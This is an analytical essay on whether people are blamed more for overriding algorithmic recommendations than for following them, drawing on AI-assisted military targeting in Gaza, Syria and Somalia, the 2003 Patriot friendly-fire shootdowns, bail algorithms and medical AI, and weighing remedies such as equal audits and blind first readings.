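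According to the Post, the reports that senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. If an analyst objected that a target had probably been confused with another man of the same name, the commander might not have known that Lavender was involved. He would then have seen a subordinate disputing what looked like ordinary intelligence.

Two former senior leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's tradition of letting low-level analysts go over their bosses' heads to warn senior commanders. Three people said that the unit's reorganisation had also removed several leaders considered resistant to AI. This is the closest the reporting comes to describing punishment for doubting the machines, but those leaders objected to a programme, and the Post does not say that they were removed for rejecting particular targets.

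Low rank was less of an obstacle to adding people. One officer Abraham interviewed said that on a slow day he added about 1,200 new targets, on his own initiative, to software that tracked when people were at home. He said such decisions did not go to senior levels.

### Which mistakes come to light

An officer could approve the wrong man, and neither he nor his commander would ever find out. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior suspects marked by AI, to save time, and that they often did not know whether the target himself had been killed. The army also gave up a way of learning whether Lavender was still 90% accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says there has been no indication of any process for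 correcting the model while it is in use.

An American strike in Syria shows how an error can stay hidden even when a survivor speaks out. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the strike, which took place in 2019 during the US special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

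The commander that night had soldiers a few hundred metres from an unidentified vehicle. If he had let it pass and it had carried fighters, his own unit would have known within minutes. Wrongly letting the vehicle pass would therefore have been a more visible error than wrongly acting against it. That does not make his decision wrong, because protecting soldiers was a legitimate reason to act, and a commander with no fear of blame might have done the same.

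Casualty statistics do not reveal these hidden errors. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts that Shabibi used from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes that killed at least 25 civilians in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes that killed at least 79 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. Shortly before Maven arrived, however, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the standard for strikes there. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot tell which deaths, if any, followed from a wrong detection.

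Some wrong strikes become public scandals. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school had a website and was active on social media, and reporters soon identified the building. Within two weeks, more than 120 House Democrats had asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. They had received no official explanation by late March. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people who had failed to update the target list, and thought AI would have been unlikely to make that error. If they are right, the case is an ordinary intelligence failure, but it still shows that an analyst cannot count on every wrong approval staying hidden.

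A wrong rejection may also never come to light. One low-ranking fighter among tens of thousands may never do anything that anyone traces to him. Even if he does, somebody must search the records and find that an analyst once removed his name. Fear of blame makes more sense when the target is a battalion commander or a rocket launcher, because the next attack would lead people to ask who had known about it. After October 7, Israeli officers had a vivid example of what could happen when a threat was missed. Sariel announced in September 2024 that he planned to step down, amid questions about the intelligence failures before the attack. Those were failures to foresee an invasion, not rejections of nominated targets, but an analyst deciding whether to spare a suspect might not have drawn the distinction.

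### Accounts of people who objected

Reporting describes two analysts who tried to correct their institutions, though neither was rejecting a machine's nomination. One noticed in 2019 that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, and later reviewers did not update the database entry. The other, an experienced Israeli analyst, found Hamas's plans to break through the border. The Post reports that she could not get a meeting with her unit's top commanders before October 7.

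Neither account mentions punishment, but in both, the warning failed to reach anyone who would act on it. That could also discourage an analyst. She may approve a doubtful target because she expects an objection to take an hour and change nothing.

The accounts of Abraham's six officers can't establish how much fear of punishment added to the pressure to approve targets. All six had worked with AI targeting, and the testimony he published is about targets they approved or saw others approve. An officer who often refused might have moved to other work, or might have found that nobody minded. Interviews with officers who refused targets, and records of what happened to them, would be much better evidence than the pressures described here.

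## Do the findings from hospitals and courts hold for decisions to strike?

Armed forces probably blame an analyst more for overriding a system than for following it, because the officers who judge the analyst also chose the system and want its output. It is less clear whether the public does the same. None of the military experiments below compares blame for an officer who rejects a machine's target nomination with blame for one who approves it. The case for applying the medical and legal findings to strikes therefore rests on related experiments, a few well-documented accidents and the question of who gets to complain.

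### Experiments on blame and reliance

The experiment closest to this question involves approval from human superiors instead of a recommendation from software. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, while cancelling would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Superiors had approved the strike in every story, but some participants read about a human drone pilot and others about an AI system or an autonomous drone. Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching. They did not judge the artificial agents in the same way. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which helps to justify launching an approved strike.

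An analyst who rejects a name from a list her commanders have approved is in much the same position as that pilot, but her reason is different. The compound in the story did belong to terrorists, and the pilot cancelled the strike rather than accept a known risk to a child. The analyst doubts that the person named is a target at all, and people may find her refusal easier to forgive.

The largest military experiment on relying on a machine did not involve blame. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion that was as likely to be wrong as right, and the participant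 could keep or change the first answer.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after advice, but that figure includes cases where the adviser agreed with them. Advice that is right only half the time will agree with any first answer about half the time, and few people change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants gave up their own identification in a little under half of the cases where the adviser contradicted them.

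Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers 20% of the time after its advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Some participants learned that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in training. The first description raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. An army's approval of a system carries more weight than a line in a survey, but the small effect is a reason to doubt that assurances about testing do much on their own.

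Nobody in that experiment could get into trouble for keeping a wrong answer, so it measures automation bias rather than fear of blame. The participants were civilians, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly low-ranking personnel would do this task and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. That is plausible for recognising a shape in seven seconds, but much less so for blame, which depends on rank and on what superiors expect.

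*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The researchers varied how autonomous a battlefield system was and asked, among other things, how much people blamed a drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. This design can show whether the operator's blame changes as the machine does more, but because the mistake was always lethal, it cannot show whether people would be harder on an operator who spared a real target.

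Two more recent projects address related questions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) measured how much officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges trusted AI for strategic decisions. His October 2023 survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at once. *Is Morality a Convenience*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, is about whether Americans who feel more threatened judge moral responsibility for civilian casualties differently.

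| Study | People asked | What varied | What it measured | Varied whether a human rejected a machine's advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Survey participants | Human or machine agent; launch or cancel | Blame | No, a commander had approved the strike |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Source, quality and correctness of the advice | Changed answers | No, but participants could reject it themselves |
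| Zwald and colleagues | US public | Autonomy of the system | Support, trust and blame | No |
| Lushenko | US war-college officers | Features of the AI and its use | Trust | No |
| *Is Morality a Convenience* | US public | Perceived threat | Moral responsibility for civilian deaths | No |

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army battery was using Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and leaves its crew to decide whether to fire. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The crew sent a signal that the aircraft's transponder should have answered, got no reply and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

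The Patriot crew wrongly accepted the system's classification of the aircraft, and had about a minute to avoid the mistake. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also says that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew member who waited would have correctly overridden the system, but against his training.

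The RAF's board of inquiry listed many contributory factors, but a bad decision by the Patriot crew was not among them. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The training dealt with generic threats but not false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about.

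US Central Command reached a similar view. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that a Patriot battery locked its radar on an American F-16 on 24 March. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his ship. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a battery mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too, and the centre ordered the launch after the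 reports had made everyone "increasingly confident".

If the same weakness in Patriot fooled all three posts, their agreement was little evidence that they were right. An operator with doubts would still have seen it as three opinions against one. The successive reviewers of a target nomination may likewise all be reading the same output.

Central Command again decided not to discipline anyone, and it took more than 20 months to release a summary of its findings. The pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible. The only sign of an attempt to hold anyone liable is a Reuters headline in the AI Incident Database about a woman who sued Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, over a friendly-fire death in Iraq.

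### The moral crumple zone

The Patriot crews' treatment is surprising given the argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, even if she had little control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, Elish's moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

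Her first example is a wrong override. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and its other readings suggested too much water, so the operators switched the pumps off. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

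The Three Mile Island operators and the Patriot crew both acted on misleading instruments that other people had designed. The operators overrode the machine and were publicly blamed for the accident, while the crew trusted the machine and the blame went to the system, the rules and the training. Both cases fit the blame asymmetry, but two cases chosen from different decades and industries can't establish a pattern. They do show that the nearest operator doesn't always get the blame.

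Elish herself thinks that crumple zones form only under some conditions. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software error led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the error only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. The Patriot crew was in a similar position, since its screen showed a missile and the transponder sent no signal.

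People who fail to stop a machine's mistake are sometimes blamed for it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's original safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. The local police chief nevertheless said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case is an imperfect test because she may have been looking at her phone. But police and a prosecutor investigated the driver, whereas the armed forces investigated their own Patriot crews.

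Experiments outside the military also suggest that working with a machine can increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome if his teammate was an AI than if it was another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot blame the AI, and relates what it calls "blame leakage" to Elish's idea. A military inquiry need not divide fault, and can find, as the Patriot investigators did, that many things contributed and nobody was negligent.

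### Who judges and who can complain

An analyst's superiors tend to have more reason than a jury to favour following the system. Jurors have no connection to the hospital, but a commander who reviews an analyst's mistake may have approved the software, set its required accuracy and signed off on the same strike. If he calls the analyst careless for following the system, he also criticises himself. He has no such reason to be lenient when an analyst wrongly rejects a recommendation.

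Commanders would also probably judge people by whether they followed procedure. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado partly because they had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. Doctors are judged by a looser test, what a responsible colleague might have done, which leaves more room to criticise someone who followed the software. German physicians judged doctors more leniently than American laypeople did, so people judging their own profession aren't always harsher. Analysts who know how poor the data can be might defend a colleague who rejected a target, but they would not usually run the inquiry.

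In a hospital, both kinds of error leave a patient or a family who can sue. The foreign civilians harmed by a wrong strike usually have no access to the evidence and no forum in which to present it. A wrongly spared target may go on to kill people on the analyst's own side, whose families and politicians do have a forum. The airmen's families and the British government had far more influence than a family in Gaza or Iraq would, but nobody was punished.

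Secrecy widens the difference between military strikes and decisions in hospitals and courts. A malpractice claimant's lawyer can obtain the scan, the software's flag and the time of each. But according to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, it took an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars to identify the first publicly known victim of AI-assisted targeting, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024.

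*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that AI-enabled systems can give investigators more evidence against a commander than memory would, because they can log the information considered and the options rejected. That is true if investigators have access to the log and want to use it. If only an analyst's superiors can read it, they get a complete list of the targets she turned down, and no outsider can use it to ask about the ones she approved.

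Mock-juror studies miss differences in how often mistakes are discovered, because they show every participant the error. An analyst's expected blame for a mistake is the blame that would follow discovery multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry would assign 10 units of blame for a wrong strike and 5 for a wrongly rejected target, and that 1 in 100 wrong strikes reaches an inquiry but 1 in 20 wrong rejections does. The expected blame is 0.1 for the strike and 0.25 for the rejection, so the analyst has more reason to fear the rejection, even though jurors reading both files would blame the strike twice as much.

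### When the recommended act is to kill

A target nomination is a recommendation to act, so its nearest medical parallel is the appendicitis score that favoured operating. But the early finding that jurors punished doctors for ignoring that score does not appear in the published article. The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Operating and waiting both endanger the patient the doctor is trying to help, while a strike endangers people who were not asked to accept the risk.

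Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but since 2023 the US Defense Department's law of war manual has instructed commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. An analyst who rejects a doubtful target nomination can therefore say that she followed the rules, while a radiologist who ignores a flag has no similar presumption to rely on.

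Observers may also see rejecting a target as a failure to act, which people tend to regret less than a harmful action. If the spared man later attacks someone, the attack is his crime. That makes the analyst more like the judge who released a drunk driver than the radiologist who missed a bleed. Ozer and colleagues' readers did not blame the judge noticeably more for overriding the algorithm than for following it. The court findings may therefore predict public reactions to a wrong rejection better than the medical findings.

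Wrongly striking and wrongly holding fire do different kinds of harm, which makes them hard to compare fairly. An experimenter could hold the harm fixed by having civilians die in every version, after an officer strikes either on the software's advice or against it. Participants would probably judge the officer more harshly for ignoring a warning that the building was a home. That greater blame for overriding the software would protect civilians, but only if the software gives such warnings, which a system that only proposes targets does not.

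### Stronger or weaker than in a hospital?

The asymmetry should be strongest where wrongly rejecting a recommendation immediately endangers the analyst's own side. A Patriot operator who holds fire against a real missile may lose his unit within a minute. Like the commander in Syria, he has a good reason to act apart from blame, but the training to trust the system and the inquiries that cleared crews for doing so would also push him to act.

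An analyst who wrongly rejects a recommendation to strike a suspected junior fighter in a family home seems to face a much smaller penalty, since the error would probably stay hidden and the law supports her decision if she had real doubts. The medical findings may well overstate the danger to her of overriding the algorithm. But there is reason for caution, because people in Malle and colleagues' surveys blamed a pilot for cancelling a strike even though it put a child's life at risk.

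In such cases, agreeing with the algorithm still protects people from blame, and it does so more in targeting than in medicine. A patient can still sue a radiologist who agreed with the AI, whereas the Israeli officers' testimony suggests that nobody had to answer for a wrong approval. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes pessimists' worry that soldiers who can blame a technological aid have less incentive to take care, but soldiers may not even need to blame the aid if nobody asks them to explain a mistake.

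## When is harsher blame for an override deserved, and what lowers it when it is not?

A person deserves harsher blame for a wrong override when she knew the aid was usually more accurate than she was and had no good information of her own against its recommendation. Most bail judges in the best available study seem to have overridden their algorithm in roughly this way, though they may not have known how poorly their overrides worked out. But a wrong acceptance can be just as careless. And when a wrong rejection does much less harm than a wrong approval, a careful person will often override an aid that is more accurate than she is. Researchers have tested only two of the main remedies for undeserved blame on people who assign blame, both times with mock jurors.

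### The case for harsher blame

Suppose that software finds brain bleeds more accurately than most radiologists do, and that a radiologist who knows this sees nothing on a scan the software has flagged. If she knows nothing about the patient that the software missed, the flag is more likely to be right than she is, so she decides badly if she reports the scan as clear. A colleague who trusts the same software when it misses a bleed makes the better decision, even though both patients suffer the same harm.

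The argument holds only if the aid is more accurate in cases like this one, the person knew that or had reason to know it, and she lacked special information. It concerns the decision rather than its result, so it applies equally if the scan turns out to be clear, although in practice hardly anyone would blame her then.

### How good are judges' overrides?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether judges make better decisions than an algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for a score of 6. Defendants stayed in jail in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, and judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended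 detaining.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, because a judge may override when she accepts more risk than the algorithm's designers did. If she released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested had she released the 85% with the lowest scores. Counting the overrides that went wrong would not have been enough, since nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To estimate this for low-scoring defendants, they used the cases of judges who released nearly everyone with low scores. Those cases show how such defendants behave when free because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

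At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's scores would have. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The 90% figure changed little when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society.

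The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with a stronger group, everyone else. The two groups overrode it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not distinguish them, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

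The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict it. At the same risk score, the weaker judges set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often, while the stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

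This is good evidence that a typical judge in that city was likely to get worse results when she relied on her own ranking of defendants instead of the algorithm's, but weaker evidence that she deserved blame. She may have known that the algorithm was fairly accurate, but she had no figures on how her own overrides turned out, and a judge in the stronger group would have had no more reason to trust herself. The setting also gave judges little information to add. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. A radiologist who studies the scan, or a judge who questions the defendant, has more evidence of her own to weigh against the software's recommendation.

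Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found that hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and that most departures from guidelines on a heart-rhythm disorder had no measurable justification. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

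A penalty for every override would fall on both groups of judges alike, since they override equally often. It would probably reduce misconduct in that city overall, but it would also discourage the few judges who improve on the algorithm from overriding it.

### What average accuracy leaves open

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor in England is not negligent merely because she overrode more accurate software. Software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform her, and the available figures seldom show whether it does. Her patient may also differ from those in the training data. A claimant would have to show that the software's advantage was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which Berz thinks is rarely possible.

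The argument is weaker than it seems, because a record of being right nine times in ten is some evidence that the software is right about a doctor's next patient, unless something sets that patient apart. It therefore works best for a doctor who can say what made the case unusual, and Berz's own scheme largely reflects this. Once a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed a tool, a doctor who rejects its advice must give clinical reasons. Even then, she must be able to understand in clinical terms why the software produced its recommendation, because otherwise she cannot weigh it against what she sees.

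An algorithm may also be less accurate in a hospital than it was in testing. Berz cites studies in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. An Israeli analyst would likewise have had good reason to doubt Lavender's 90% accuracy figure once the army lowered the score needed for a strike.

A reviewer who never overrides the software adds nothing to it, but one who overrides it badly does worse than the software alone, as most judges in Angelova's study did.

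Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can be right to override it. In a hypothetical example, software examines 50 homes and 50 real targets and classifies 90% of each correctly. An analyst who looks at the same buildings classifies 80% of each correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

| | Homes | Real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Software nominates, analyst agrees | 1 | 36 |
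| Software nominates, analyst disagrees | 4 | 9 |
| Software does not nominate | 45 | 5 |

She disagrees with 13 nominations and is wrong about nine of them. A superior who looked up the results would find that the software had been right more than twice as often as she had, and might tell her to stop overriding it. But if a wrong strike does 4 units of harm and a wrong rejection does 1, approving all 13 does 16 units of harm and rejecting them does 9. She should keep rejecting them, even though most of her rejections will be wrong. In the stroke case, wrongly rejecting a flag is usually the worse error, because missing a bleed usually does much more harm than ordering another scan. Harsher blame for rejecting a flag is therefore easier to defend than harsher blame for rejecting a target.

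### Disagreeing with a machine that gives no reasons

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask what a doctor owes her patient when she and an AI system disagree. They start from second opinions between doctors. If a colleague disagrees with her diagnosis, the doctor in charge has to justify keeping it, and the two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. She also has to justify keeping it when an AI system disagrees, but she can't exchange reasons with the system. Even if it shows which features of a scan influenced its result, Kempt and Nagel think she has to interpret those features herself, using her own assumptions.

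Kempt and Nagel consider the objection that accuracy is reason enough to follow the machine, and that a doctor who follows a certified system into a mistake is somewhat less responsible for it. They reply that accuracy lets a doctor pick a side without resolving the disagreement. In their example, a colleague with an excellent record disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because his record would still be evidence and she would need a reason to ignore it.

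Their solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor can go ahead if the AI agrees with her initial diagnosis but must ask another doctor if it contradicts her. Many doctors say they would do this anyway. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 108 of 160 physicians (68%) said they would want a third opinion if they disagreed with an AI system that was more accurate than they were, and 18 (11%) would side with the AI.

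Kempt and Nagel's rule protects a doctor who overrides, since a colleague has backed her, but it also makes overriding more work than accepting. Jongsma and Sand reply in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be the same for both. They have a point, because agreement can be mistaken too. The Patriot posts that took Lieutenant White's jet for a missile all agreed, so the rule would not have called for another opinion, although a fresh look at the evidence might have saved him.

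In target review, the rule would send each disputed nomination to another analyst, who should see neither the software's result nor her colleague's opinion. Otherwise she may just side with the majority. A unit that wanted to check agreement as well as disagreement would also send her some undisputed nominations.

### The same test for overrides and acceptances

A fair reviewer would ask whether a careful person with the same information and time could have made the same choice, given how bad each possible error would have been. She would consider what the decision-maker knew about the algorithm's accuracy in similar cases and what they could have found out by checking. She would ignore the outcome and judge decisions to follow the algorithm by the same standard.

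A radiologist who rejects a flag because an old scan shows that the spot is a harmless calcium deposit deserves no blame, even if she turns out to be wrong. She does deserve blame if she rejects it without looking at the scan again, whether or not she turns out to be right. If she sees a bleed but signs off on the software's finding that there is none, she deserves at least as much blame, because she had evidence against the result and disregarded it. Berz similarly argues that a doctor who follows an endorsed tool within its intended use has probably acted reasonably, but may be liable if she ignores test results that contradict it or uses it on patients for whom nobody has validated it.

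Under this test, wrong overrides could still attract more blame on average in a court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a judge would be blamed for careless reasoning, and equally so whether she had overridden the recommendation or accepted it.

Telling people to ignore an outcome they already know probably isn't enough, since even the participants in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment who thought outcomes should not count were swayed by them. A malpractice jury has to hear about the injury, but a hospital or an intelligence unit could reduce this effect in its internal reviews by hiding the results from reviewers and mixing in cases that ended well.

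Under this test, blame for a decision on a target nomination would also depend on whether the analyst had any chance to decide well. An analyst who has 20 seconds and knows only that the target is male cannot find evidence that the software is wrong. Most of the blame for his wrong approvals belongs to whoever set the time limit and decided what he would see.

### Remedies tested on mock jurors

Telling mock jurors how often the AI errs reduced the penalty for a wrong override, although in the lung-cancer case it did not narrow the gap between overriding and agreeing. In target review, the officers who judge the analyst would need to know what share of nominations prove false for each type of target and each range of scores, since a single average would not help them much. The most useful figure would be how often the software is right when an analyst disagrees with it, and the army could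 learn that only by following up rejected nominations as well as strikes.

Disclosing the software's accuracy can also make blame less fair. A reassuring figure gives an excuse to people who approve recommendations without checking them, as it did for the Israeli officers who settled their doubts by remembering that the machine was statistically fine. An average can hide a group of cases in which the software is usually wrong, such as those of men who have lent their phones to relatives.

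The other tested remedy is to make a judgement before seeing the algorithm's. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Bernstein told AJMC that each practice has to weigh the extra reading time against the liability. An independent first reading might also prevent some of the mistakes that wrong AI results cause.

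This is harder to arrange in military targeting, because the analyst usually receives a file only after the software has nominated it, so she knows the recommendation before she starts reading. A unit could mix nominated files with files the software had passed over, and reveal which were which only after she had recorded her view. That would take more analysts and far more than 20 seconds per file.

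People can also defeat the procedure. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their article, Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor might look at the machine's diagnosis first and then work backwards to a matching one of her own. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after she has given her view. The software seems the better safeguard, but it would create a record of people's first views, and an analyst who feared her superiors could learn to enter whatever she expected the software to recommend.

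### Remedies without a direct test

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that software should sometimes give no recommendation. In their model, answering "don't know" when the algorithm is least certain signals that the case is close and removes the extra penalty for going against advice. In their example, this option helps more when people are reluctant to deviate from recommendations. They also show that if the penalty for deviating from one kind of recommendation rises, the software should generally give that recommendation less often. An armed force that punishes analysts for rejecting nominations should therefore have its software make fewer of them.

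No field trial appears to have tested whether withholding advice in this way reduces blame. In military targeting, it would require a separate category of unresolved files, which analysts would have enough time to investigate without a recommendation. Commanders who were short of targets could lower the cutoff and turn unresolved files back into nominations. Analysts might also take the lack of a recommendation as a hint that the person is probably innocent, or probably guilty. Withholding advice also doesn't help when the software gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

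Institutions could also audit the same share of acceptances as of overrides, so that the risk of an audit does not discourage overrides. Auditing equal numbers would not achieve this. If analysts approve 990 nominations and reject 10, an auditor who checks ten of each examines every rejection and about 1% of the approvals.

Catching equal shares of both errors could change which one an analyst has more reason to fear. In the earlier invented example, she had more reason to fear a wrong rejection than a wrong strike, because inquiries found 1 in 20 wrong rejections but only 1 in 100 wrong strikes. If audits caught 1 in 20 of both, her expected blame for a wrong strike would rise from 0.1 units to 0.5, twice her expected blame for a wrong rejection.

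To do this, an army would have to find out whom it killed. According to Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence dropped that check for suspected junior militants. Audits could also fail if the auditors relied on the same intelligence as the software, or reported to the commander who had approved the strike. Missing records would be a further problem. Berz argues that an English court may draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that fails to preserve evidence it controls, but an armed force investigating itself has little reason to apply that rule.

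The last remedy is to move liability to the institution that adopted the system. Berz would shift part of the burden of justification from clinicians to the people who design, approve and endorse AI tools, while keeping clinicians responsible for their own reasoning. No experiment appears to have tested how this would affect overrides, but Albright's evidence from Kentucky, where the legislature's recommendation may have protected judges from blame, suggests it could discourage them. If a hospital took on all the liability when doctors wrongly accepted a recommendation and none when they wrongly overrode one, its doctors would have another reason to agree with the software.

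The protection would therefore have to cover reasonable overrides too. An analyst who reviews targets already has little to fear from a lawsuit, so changing legal liability would do little for her. She would need a written guarantee that a reasoned rejection of a target could not count against her in a promotion or a posting, and someone outside her chain of command to enforce it. The army would also need an incentive to avoid wrong strikes, such as an independent inquiry with access to the logs. Without such an incentive, moving responsibility to the institution would leave nobody answerable for a wrong strike, and commanders could still informally hold a rejected target against the analyst.
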